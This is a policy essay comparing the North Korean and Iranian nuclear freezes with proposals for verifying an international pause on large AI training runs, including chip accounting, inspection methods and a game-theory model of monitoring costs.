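| North Korea freezes its graphite reactors and related plants, and the IAEA monitors them | Within one month | November 1994 |
| The United States starts supplying heavy oil to replace lost energy | Within three months | January 1995 |
| The two sides conclude a contract for two new reactors | Within six months, if possible | December 1995 |
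| North Korea satisfies the IAEA about its past nuclear material | After much of the reactor project is complete, but before key nuclear components arrive | Never |
| North Korea finishes dismantling its old reactors and plants | When the new reactors are complete, with a target date of 2003 | Never |

The freeze covered the working 5-megawatt reactor at Yongbyon, a 50-megawatt reactor under construction there, a 200-megawatt reactor under construction at Taechon, the reprocessing plant and the fuel factory.

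North Korea and the United States both had reasons to put off the accounting. Explaining its past activity at once would have forced North Korea to admit a false declaration and give up its best bargaining chip before it received anything. The United States cared more about the rods in the cooling pond and the two large reactors than about plutonium for one or two bombs that North Korea might already have hidden. The components later gave the United States leverage, because the new reactors could not run without them.

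But the IAEA needed three to four years to complete its inspections, according to *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*, so Washington pressed North Korea to start cooperating early. If North Korea waited until the components were ready to ship, the half-built reactors would stand idle for years, and each side could blame the other for the delay.

### How much plutonium the freeze prevented

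The IAEA kept inspectors at Yongbyon throughout the freeze. They sealed equipment and installed cameras, and American technicians packed the fuel rods into steel canisters for the inspectors to seal. A halt at five known sites was easy to check, particularly since satellites can detect the heat from a running reactor. But the inspectors could not use their access to investigate past nuclear activity, because North Korea would not let them take the measurements they wanted of the waste at the reprocessing plant.

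A rough calculation gives the amount of plutonium that North Korea did not make. A graphite reactor makes about 0.9 grams of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it produces for a day. If it can produce $P$ megawatts of heat and runs on average at 80 percent of that, its output in a year is

$$0.9 \times 365 \times 0.8 \times P \approx 263P \text{ grams}.$$

The reactors are named for their electrical power, but their heat output was roughly 25, 200 and 800 megawatts. They could therefore have made about 6.6, 53 and 210 kilograms of plutonium a year. Over eight years, the small reactor alone would have made 53 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs at 5 kilograms each.

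The estimate of how much plutonium the freeze prevented is very uncertain because of the two larger, unfinished reactors. If North Korea had started the first at the beginning of 1997 and the second two years later, they would have made more than a tonne of plutonium by the end of 2002, enough for over 200 bombs. But the country suffered a famine in the mid-1990s and might have taken much longer to finish the reactors, or failed to finish them. They deteriorated during the freeze, and North Korea never completed either one, even after it was free to do so. The freeze therefore prevented the production of at least ten bombs' worth of plutonium, and perhaps many times that, but it only delayed the use of the plutonium already in the fuel rods.

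### The collapse over uranium enrichment

In October 2002 American officials visiting Pyongyang accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, the alternative to plutonium as a route to a bomb. The Americans said their hosts had admitted it, but North Korea later denied this.

The monitored freeze did not cover enrichment. Centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to concentrate the uranium-235, can fit in an ordinary building and give off little heat, so inspectors posted at a closed reactor had no way of finding them. The Agreed Framework did commit North Korea to take steps to implement a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment plants. The United States therefore had good grounds for complaint, but no routine right to search for a violation. In 1999, after months of bargaining, North Korea let Americans visit a suspicious underground site at Kumchang-ri, where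 they found empty tunnels.

In November 2002 the United States and its partners stopped the oil deliveries. North Korea removed the seals and cameras in December, expelled the inspectors and then announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its own complaint was that the new reactors were years behind schedule. Builders had poured the first concrete only in August 2002, so the deferred accounting was not due for some years.

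The Americans did not want to keep paying for a halt in plutonium production while North Korea prepared to make bombs from uranium instead. That objection was reasonable, but ending the arrangement let North Korea return to plutonium, the faster route to a bomb. American intelligence thought the enrichment plant might produce enough uranium for two or more bombs a year by the middle of the decade, but the canisters of fuel rods already contained enough plutonium for five or six. North Korea reprocessed the rods and tested a bomb in October 2006, four years before foreign scientists first saw one of its enrichment plants in 2010.

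Inspectors returned for a second freeze in 2007, but North Korea expelled them again in 2009, and the IAEA now relies mainly on satellite images. In April 2026 its director general, Rafael Grossi, estimated that North Korea had a few dozen warheads (The Straits Times, *UN watchdog says North Korea is boosting nuclear weapons capacity*). That November he reported that North Korea had extended its original enrichment plant at Yongbyon and was probably still running the 5-megawatt reactor (Arab News, *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon*, 2026).

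### Iran's suspensions and the demand to halt before talks

Iran's secret enrichment work became public in 2002. Over the next eleven years, Western governments tried three different sequences for halting the work and negotiating a full agreement.

| Period | Order | Centrifuges in place |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 to 2005 | Iran suspends enrichment, then negotiates | About 160, standing idle |
| 2006 to 2013 | Iran must suspend enrichment before full negotiations | From about 160 to more than 19,000 |
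| 2014 to 2015 | Iran limits enrichment under daily inspection while it negotiates | More than 19,000, with about half running |

In October 2003 Iran promised Britain, France and Germany that it would voluntarily suspend all enrichment activities. Acton (2026), in *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past*, describes the wording as a diplomatic fudge. Iran believed it could still make centrifuge parts and produce uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, as long as it did not feed the gas into them. The Europeans thought Iran had agreed to stop those activities too, and the deal collapsed within a year.

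A second agreement, in November 2004, listed the suspended activities in more detail but was vague about what would follow. Iran agreed to negotiate "objective guarantees" that its programme was peaceful. The Europeans took this to mean that Iran would give up enrichment permanently, which Iran refused to do. In August 2005 Iran restarted its conversion plant at Isfahan, which makes the gas used in enrichment, and early the next year it resumed enrichment.

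Iran enriched no uranium for more than two years, but it kept preparing to. Hassan Rouhani, who led its negotiators, said in a speech published in 2005 that Iran had installed equipment at Isfahan during the talks. Clearer wording in the agreement could have stopped that work, but it would not have settled whether Iran could enrich in the long run, and the Europeans valued a suspension mainly as a step towards a permanent end to enrichment.

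From 2006 the United States, the Europeans, Russia and China offered Iran negotiations on a wider settlement if it first stopped enriching uranium. The Security Council legally required Iran to suspend enrichment that July and added sanctions in December. Western governments did not want Iran to install more centrifuges during the talks. Iranian leaders thought their recent suspension had gained them little, so they refused to give up their main bargaining chip before negotiations began.

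This precondition did not stop the growth in enrichment that it was meant to prevent. Over the next seven years, Iran installed roughly 19,000 centrifuges, began enriching to 20 percent in 2010 and opened a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. The Americans softened their position in 2008 and largely dropped it in 2009, so the precondition does not explain all of the growth. The sanctions of these years also gave Iran a reason to negotiate later. But a limit of 3,000 centrifuges, the number Iran had in late 2007, would have been a much better starting point for the West than the one it accepted in 2013.

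### The interim deal of November 2013

On 24 November 2013 Iran and the six powers agreed on the Joint Plan of Action. It let Iran enrich uranium up to 5 percent, but barred it from installing more centrifuges or adding to its stock of low-enriched uranium gas. Iran also had to dilute half of its uranium gas enriched to 20 percent and turn the rest into a solid form that was harder to enrich. IAEA inspectors could visit Natanz and Fordow every day.

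In return, Iran received $4.2 billion of its frozen money in instalments, some of which depended on the IAEA confirming that the dilution was on schedule. The most important sanctions stayed in place until a full agreement, which gave Iran a reason to keep negotiating. Iran kept its centrifuges and could have resumed full enrichment if the talks had failed.

The Joint Plan of Action with Iran took effect on 20 January 2014 and was supposed to last six months. An IAEA report circulated by the United Nations (2016) lists the extensions that kept it in force until January 2016. Long negotiations were much less dangerous than before, because Iran's capacity to enrich was no longer growing during them. The interim limits were less strict than the halts of 2003 and 2004, and Iran could accept them for two years without giving up its claim to a right to enrich.

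### Sanctions relief on Implementation Day

The full agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015, set out Iran's limits, how they would be checked and the benefits to Iran in what Acton calls "159 pages of eye-watering detail". Iran had to carry out its main nuclear steps before the other countries lifted their sanctions. The United States and the European Union prepared the legal orders to lift them in October, but they took effect only when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had finished those steps.

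That took six months. On 16 January 2016 the IAEA issued its confirmation in *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016). The same day, the United Nations, the European Union and the United States lifted or waived their nuclear sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, January 21*. Iran regained access to foreign banks and to billions of dollars in frozen assets.

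| | Before the agreement's limits | From January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges in place | More than 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich |
| Low-enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | At most 300 kg |
| Highest permitted enrichment | 5 percent under the interim deal | 3.67 percent |
| American estimate of the time needed to make the uranium for one bomb | Two to three months | About a year |

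The limit of 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride left Iran with too little enriched uranium for a weapon. That amount contains about 203 kilograms of uranium, of which about 7.4 kilograms is uranium-235 at 3.67 percent enrichment. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for a bomb. To make one, Iran would also have had to enrich a great deal of natural uranium, using fewer than a third of its old centrifuges, while inspectors watched.

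In *Implementation Day Report*, Albright, Stricker and Kelleher-Vergantini complained that the IAEA had published little more than a checklist, with few details of how Iran had met each requirement. They still concluded that the extensive limits were in place. Outsiders could not repeat the inspectors' work, but the governments that had to lift the sanctions could compare the inspectors' findings with their own intelligence.

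In December 2015 the IAEA reported that Iran had run a coordinated effort to develop a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003, and that some of the work had continued until 2009. Iran denied this. The IAEA's board closed the inquiry two weeks later, a month before Implementation Day, although Iran had not answered every question. Lifting the sanctions did not require a full confession. If it had, Iran would probably have kept its 19,000 centrifuges while the argument continued.

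### How the agreement ended

President Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Three months earlier, as Acton notes, his director of national intelligence had publicly assessed that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits a year after the withdrawal and started enriching uranium to 60 percent in 2021.

Questions about Iran's past activity also resurfaced in 2019, when inspectors began investigating uranium traces at places Iran had never declared. By November 2024, according to USIP's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program*, Iran had still not explained the traces at Turquzabad and Varamin. The suspicious activity dated from before 2003. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board found Iran in breach of its obligations for not cooperating with this inquiry.

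Iran announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June 2025. Israel attacked that morning, and the visit never took place. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, and Iran then suspended its cooperation with the inspectors. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reported in November that the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held any nuclear material.

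Just before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for roughly ten bombs by the IAEA's measure. Iran would need to enrich it further to reach the usual weapons grade of 90 percent, but about 99 percent of the enrichment work is already done.

In September 2025 Iran agreed to restart some inspections, but Britain, France and Germany had already invoked a clause in the 2015 agreement that let them restore the old United Nations sanctions without a Security Council vote that Russia or China could veto. The sanctions returned on 28 September, and Iran said it would suspend the inspection arrangement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. One of the restored demands was that Iran stop all enrichment, as it had been legally required to do in 2006.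 The bombing had probably already stopped enrichment at the known plants, but nobody was there to check.

### The undefined freeze of 2026

In February 2026 American negotiators in Geneva demanded that Iran dismantle its three main nuclear sites and hand over its enriched uranium. i24NEWS's *Iran to propose to US a temporary halt to uranium enrichment* described an Iranian plan to suspend most nuclear work for three to five years, dilute the uranium in phases and give inspectors access at every stage. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. By April the Americans were asking for a 20-year halt to enrichment, while Iran still offered three to five years, according to Newsmax's *US, Iran Eye Interim Deal as Nuclear Talks Stall* (2026).

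On 17 June the two presidents signed a memorandum that left the length of any halt to later talks. Until a final deal, Iran would maintain the "current status quo" of its nuclear programme, and the United States would impose no new sanctions and send no more forces to the region, according to the text Axios (2026) published. The negotiators gave themselves 60 days to reach that deal.

Acton compares the memorandum with the vague suspension of 2003. It did not clearly forbid Iran from digging out the enriched uranium buried under a bombed site and calling the work environmental protection, though Washington would see that as a violation. Iran's stocks were also unknown. Inspectors had no recent baseline in 2026, whereas in 2013 they could compare each new count with an earlier one. JINSA's *How the MOU's Nuclear Status Quo Negates a Good Iran Deal*, from an American institute that favours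 close ties with Israel, points out that without inspectors it was hard even to establish the condition of the underground enrichment plants.

The memorandum also brought forward some of the sanctions relief. The U.S. Treasury quickly licensed Iranian oil sales until 21 August (Davenport, 2026, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*). An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) argued that this reversed the logic of the 2015 deal, since Iran gained before anyone had verified its restraint. Some early relief was defensible because the licence was temporary and the memorandum was also meant to end a war, but it left the United States with less to offer in exchange for inspections.

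The two governments disagreed about when those inspections should begin. Vice President JD Vance said after the first talks that discussions on inspections would start that week. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, replied that there was no plan for access to the bombed sites and that the two governments would settle the matter in the final agreement. The ceasefire broke down about two weeks after Pakistan announced it, and no final agreement followed.

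In September the IAEA board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 in favour and three against, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which reported that new penalties were unlikely because Russia and China could veto them. The board had put off the referral several times since June 2025 to give Iran a chance to cooperate, according to the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026).

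By mid-November, inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station but no other Iranian facility since the 2026 war began. *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (The Business Times) reported that they could not locate the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. Grossi proposed that inspectors return gradually. Gharibabadi replied that they could not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and the United States had met Iran's conditions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). The newspaper also reported that Grossi had seen no sign of Iran rebuilding the damaged plants. Production may therefore be lower than at any time since 2006, although inspectors know less about the existing uranium.

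The two sides have hardly moved closer on enrichment. In November Trump suggested he no longer needed a deal. On 1 December the UN secretary general, António Guterres, proposed letting Iran keep limited enrichment in exchange for guarantees of free navigation in the Gulf, but expected the deadlock to last (The National's *US decision to attack Iran a 'clear miscalculation', says Guterres* (2026)).

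### Whether freezing first was worthwhile

Supporters of freezing first can cite how much material and equipment the agreements blocked or removed. The Agreed Framework kept North Korea from making at least 53 kilograms of plutonium, and probably ended two reactors that could have made far more. The agreements with Iran removed about 97 percent of its enriched uranium and two-thirds of its centrifuges. Stricter opening demands had produced worse results. When asked to allow inspections of its waste sites in 1993, North Korea threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Iran built most of its centrifuges while refusing to halt before talks.

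Critics say that a freeze stops only the activity the other side knows about, so a government can agree to one and move its effort elsewhere. North Korea is their best example, because it worked on enrichment while the United States supplied it with oil in exchange for keeping its reactors closed. The argument fits Iran less well, because the uranium traces came from old activity and nobody has shown that Iran ran a secret enrichment plant while the United States was in the 2015 agreement. That agreement failed because the United States left it, and a complete history of Iran's work before 2003 would not have stopped Trump from withdrawing.

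Delaying the accounting also made it harder, because evidence disappears and witnesses die. The Agreed Framework added to the delay by tying the accounting to a construction project that was always late. A fixed date for the accounting, with some inspections of the waste sites in the first years, would have given the IAEA a better chance of establishing what North Korea had done. But North Korea might have refused those terms, and in October 1994 it had 8,000 fuel rods ready to reprocess.

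North Korea's nuclear programme has grown since 1994, which makes a freeze at known sites less valuable. In 1994 closing Yongbyon would have stopped all known plutonium production. North Korea says that at the 2019 Hanoi summit it offered to dismantle all of Yongbyon in return for partial sanctions relief, but the Americans wanted a deal to cover much more of the programme. In *After Hanoi, What Now?*, Tierney and McKeon (2019) recommended pressing for an end to fissile material production and then closing Yongbyon under inspection, though they knew that North Korea had undeclared plants elsewhere. By 2025 the North had four enrichment facilities, according to South Korea's unification minister, as reported in The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). At least one of them, at Kangson near Pyongyang, would keep running if Yongbyon closed.

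## What a pause on large AI training would stop, and how it could be checked

The freezes in North Korea and Iran closed or limited known nuclear plants, but both countries still knew how to run them. A pause on AI training would leave even more in place. Developers would stop training more powerful models but would keep their existing models, their chips and their researchers' knowledge.

The AI model behind a chatbot is a file of billions of numbers, called weights. A training run is the computation that repeatedly adjusts these weights until the model performs well on its training data. Developers first build a model from scratch (pre-training) and then adapt it (post-training). Using the finished model (inference) does not change the weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can do it. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it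 takes. The largest runs use thousands of specialised chips for months. Inspectors can count chips much more easily than files or ideas, so proposals for checking a pause usually start with the chips.

### The limits in MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts articles for a possible treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would halt large AI training, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think companies are on course to build superintelligent AI before anyone knows how to control it. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such a halt.

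| Size of the training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Developers submit code and data, use only approved techniques and need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Post-training above $10^{23}$ FLOP, including further training of models that predate the agreement | Ban |

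The draft's main limit, $10^{24}$ FLOP, is lower than the amount of compute developers had already used to train some models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed $10^{24}$. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below the current maximum. But that treaty also made navies scrap ships, while the draft would let people keep using existing AI models. Developers have published the weights of many of these models, so no government could recall them.

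The draft limits computation because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Computation is an imperfect substitute, since better methods let developers reach the same capability with less of it. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed falls to a third each year. To keep capability constant at that rate, the ban would have to fall after $n$ years to

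$$\frac{10^{24}}{3^n} \text{ FLOP}.$$

In a little over four years, the ban would have to start at $10^{22}$ FLOP, the threshold at which the draft now requires only monitoring. Eventually the ban would cover ordinary consumer computers.

For this reason the draft also halts some research, restricting work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on designing and making better AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. The two governments would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models.

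The research halt is probably the hardest part of the draft to verify. A large project needs many people and chips, but a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new method without attracting much attention. If the halt failed, the limit on computation would gradually lose its value, even if inspectors accounted for every chip.

Models still in use during a pause could also become a problem. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough to substantially speed up the development of superintelligence. Later models might be, and inspectors would then have to check what the models were doing as well as whether anyone was training new ones. Scher and colleagues say this would be much harder, and give it as a reason not to wait.

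### The deadlines for declaring and gathering chips

The draft counts chips in H100-equivalents, each with the computing power of one H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Any group of linked or neighbouring chips with more power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

The number 16 follows from the limits on training. Under fairly optimistic assumptions, an H100 performs about $10^{15}$ useful operations a second. A run of $F$ FLOP on $N$ chips therefore takes roughly

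$$t = \frac{F}{N \times 10^{15}} \text{ seconds}.$$

Sixteen chips would take about a week to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP and two years to reach $10^{24}$. A thousand chips would reach $10^{24}$ in 12 days, and 100,000 in less than three hours.

The training ban in Article IV has no grace period. Article V gives each government 120 days after entry into force to find its clusters, gather them into declared facilities and submit a baseline declaration of their locations, types and quantities, with serial numbers where available. Governments would then update the declaration at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. The ban could therefore begin up to four months before the first declaration was complete. The equivalent gap under the INF Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention was about one month.

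The gap would be less serious for the largest data centres, because their buildings and power supply are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think governments could locate large sites in days or weeks, and that intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find. They also suggest a staggered version in which sites with more than 100,000 would have to comply within 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 within the next 30. Starting with the largest sites would shorten the unverified period at the sites where cheating could go fastest, but it would also give a dishonest government more time to hide smaller groups of chips.

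Under a useful safeguard in Article VII, if inspectors cannot tell whether a site is obeying the rules, its chips must be switched off until they can. Checking that a machine is off requires little new technology. American officials had a similar idea for closed reactors in 1964. But switching off the chips would be expensive because they also run the AI services that people use every day.

The draft provides for up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country at suspicious undeclared sites, with access within 24 hours. But each inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. In 1946, Baruch had tried to remove the same kind of veto from atomic control. The two countries would still run their own intelligence operations, and a refusal would look suspicious, but nobody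 could learn from it what was in the building.

### What inspectors would need to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides the problem into four questions. Are a developer's declarations about its computing accurate? Does the declared work obey the rules? Is anyone doing undeclared work in known data centres? Are there hidden data centres? Inspectors have to check all four, but a cheat has to get past only one check and will normally choose the weakest. If inspectors had a 90 percent chance of catching a violation with each of the first three checks but only 30 percent with the last, their overall chance of catching a cheat would be about 30 percent.

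The table summarises the main methods and how ready they were according to Scher and colleagues, Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024).

| Method | What it can show | Readiness in 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | How many chips a country has, and where | Feasible for new chips and large sites, doubtful for small ones |
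| Data-centre inspection | Whether declared chips are present, or switched off | Possible at once if governments grant access |
| Workload records signed by chips | Which code and data produced a model | Some features exist, but probably not secure enough |
| Re-running samples | Whether declared work really happened | Needs better tests and computers that both sides trust |
| Power sensors | Roughly how much work the chips did | Unsolved technical problems |
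| Network monitoring | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | Devices and analysis need development |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Possible violations of any kind | Available early, but of uncertain effectiveness |

Baker and colleagues focused on activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. By the formula above, 3,000 H100s running for three months could perform about $2.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, 23 times MIRI's limit. Methods that worked well at that scale might therefore miss a much smaller run that the MIRI draft would forbid. Governments would have to choose between a higher limit, which they could check with more confidence, and a lower one, which might be safer but would need more intrusive inspection.

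### Counting chips and visiting data centres

New chips are the easiest to count because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine essential to producing them. Inspectors could record chips as they left the factory and track them to a declared data centre. China's growing domestic industry makes this harder, though Scher and colleagues still think it feasible.

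Existing chips are harder to account for. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. Old chips would still matter after new ones outnumbered them, because the danger depends on how many are missing, not on their share of the total. If a country had the equivalent of 4 million H100s and inspectors found 99 percent, the missing 40,000 could reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in about seven hours if they worked together efficiently. Estimates of Russia's uranium stock present a similar problem.

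Scher and Thiergart write that, without new technology, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to check that none are removed. As with the gate monitoring at Votkinsk, inspectors would still have to tell banned activity from permitted activity, because the same chips can be used for both training and inference.

### Checking what the chips are doing

One solution is for the chips to keep records. A security feature can make a chip run only approved basic software, which could then sign a certificate of the code and data behind each result. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets inspectors and the developer run an agreed test on a model without the inspectors seeing its weights or the developer seeing the test questions. The UK AI Security Institute used versions of this technology in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the software organisation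 OpenMined, according to Baker and colleagues. The pilot dealt with safety tests that both sides wanted to run, so it is limited evidence of how well the technology would work against a government determined to cheat.

Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips, or the next generation, would resist such a government. Security researchers have repeatedly broken similar features, and manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after selling the chip. Replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Each side would also have to trust chips that the other side's companies might have designed or made.

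Inspectors could instead check the records on a separate set of computers. A developer would save its work at regular points during training, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen segments to see if they got nearly the same result. If a share $q$ of the segments is false and inspectors can recognise a false one every time, the chance of finding at least one in $k$ random checks is about

$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

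Fifty checks have a 92 percent chance of finding a false segment if 5 percent of the segments are false, but only a 39 percent chance if 1 percent are. In practice inspectors would sometimes fail to recognise a false segment, and Baker and colleagues list better tests for this among the unsolved problems. The computers would also have to be secure enough for one government to trust the results and for the other to trust that nobody would steal its models, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

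A perfect record of declared work does not rule out undeclared work. Inspectors would compare the declared work with the total amount the chips could have done, using sensors for power, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Even a small margin of error can leave room for a lot of undeclared work. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the sensors and records account for 98 percent, the remaining 144,000 chip-hours are enough for about $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, or half of MIRI's limit, every month. The same 2 percent would matter far less under a limit of $10^{26}$ FLOP.

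Devices on the network could record a sample of the data passing between chips and check whether it fits the declared work. A simpler approach is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Training usually requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so the chips could still answer users' questions but would be inefficient at training a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology and without seeing any code. Slower connections would make cheating harder even if nobody monitored the data. They could become less effective if researchers found ways to train with less communication, which is one reason the MIRI draft restricts research on training across scattered sites.

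Company employees might notice violations that the monitoring equipment missed. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, and the MIRI draft would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. Baker and colleagues consider these methods relatively simple but do not know how well they would work, since that depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal they are.

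### How long the equipment would take to install

Inspectors could start counting chips almost immediately, but most of the other methods would take years. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The device would sit beside the chip and compare the chip's memory contents with the declared work.

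For security features inside the chips, Scher and colleagues rely on estimates from *Secure, Governable Chips* by Onni Aarne and colleagues (2024). Developing features that could resist a state cheating in secret would take two to five years, although weaker versions might be ready in months. Scher and colleagues hope that fitting them to existing chips would take another one or two years, for a total of three to seven, if inspectors had already located the chips. Waiting for new chips to replace the old ones instead could take about four years after development. In November 2025 they knew of no significant progress since the original estimate, so they did not shorten it.

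These are rough estimates by researchers who want governments to develop the technology, and nobody has tested a complete system against a hostile state. Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but many of the devices did not yet exist. They said the work also lacked funding, pilot programmes and attempts by independent experts to defeat the proposed systems. A government that wanted to pause training within a year would probably have to rely on inspectors, cameras, intelligence, slower connections and switched-off chips.

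### Why a pause could become harder to enforce

A halt in missile production leaves the number of missiles unchanged if both sides comply. During a halt in AI training, however, companies could go on building data centres, so a country that broke the agreement in its second year would have more computing power than if it had cheated on the first day. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out what this could mean for an agreement between two rivals. Gan wanted a test for proposals such as Plan A, a scheme from the AI Futures Project for a five-year pause.

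In his model, one country starts six months ahead. At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from learning from the leader, and the rest comes from its own research. If only the leader stops, the follower has less to learn as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to close the six-month gap.

If both countries agree to pause and the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to discover this and restart its own programme before the follower catches up. Gan calls the time available the response window. If the follower cheats on the first day, the window is 12 months. Computing power doubles every six months during the pause. Research does not speed up in proportion, but its capacity still doubles every year in the model, so a follower that cheats later catches up faster. The window shrinks to 8.61 months if the follower waits a year and 5.74 months if it waits two, even though the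 leader's visible advantage stays the same.

The American standard of the 1970s required detecting cheating in time to respond. By that standard, inspections that were good enough at the start of an AI pause might be too slow two years later. In Gan's example, inspectors take ten months to discover cheating that began in month 12. The same delay would have been short enough at the start of the pause, but this time the follower would have caught up before the inspectors discovered the cheating.

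### When monitoring costs more than it is worth

Gan then asks whether both countries would choose to pay for enough monitoring. He scores each outcome by how good it would be for a country.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $C$ | Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| $T$ | The country advances and its rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| $R$ | Both countries race | 1.0 |
| $w$ | Response window, in months | Starts at 12 and shrinks |
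| $m$ | Strength of monitoring, as the average rate of discoveries per month while a country is cheating | Chosen by the two countries |
| $\eta$ | Cost to each country of one unit of $m$ | 27 |

A country that waits while its rival advances scores lowest, at 0.6. The scores combine the value of surviving, the value of controlling advanced AI, the chance of a catastrophe and the cost of development. Gan sets the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if both countries pause and 40 percent if both race. Each country therefore gains $C-R=1.5$ from a pause, before paying for monitoring.

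Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. With monitoring of strength $m$, the chance that a cheat escapes discovery throughout the window is $e^{-mw}$. An undiscovered cheat gets $T$, while discovery leads to a race and a payoff of $R$. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

$$C \geq e^{-mw}T + (1-e^{-mw})R.$$

Solving for $m$ gives the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating:

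$$m \geq \frac{1}{w}\ln\frac{T-R}{C-R}.$$

In the example, the logarithm is $\ln(2.2/1.5)=0.383$. A window half as long needs twice as much monitoring. But neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the pause, so $\eta m$ cannot exceed $C-R$. The two conditions can both hold only if

$$w \geq \frac{27 \times 0.383}{1.5} = 6.89 \text{ months}.$$

The next table shows how the cost rises during a planned pause of 36 months.

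| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from pausing | Is the agreement supportable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.5 | No |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the two countries would no longer consider the pause worthwhile. If monitoring cost half as much, they could support the agreement at least until month 31.8. By then, too little of the pause would remain for a cheater to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule, so Gan's calculation would no longer apply. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would not sign the agreement.

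The agreement also loses support sooner if the leader is slow to restart after discovering a violation. Support ends at month 14.8 if restarting takes one month and at month 10.9 if it takes two. If the follower promises to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors check this too, support lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9, because the pause becomes more valuable to both countries.

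Faster growth in computing power has the opposite effect. If computing power doubled every three months, support would end at month 10.9. This is a good argument for the provision in the MIRI draft that lets the Executive Council limit yearly chip production. Gan does not model such a limit, but slowing the growth of computing power would keep the response window open longer. The limit would also be easier to enforce than many of the other rules because few factories make the chips.

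### How much weight the dates can bear

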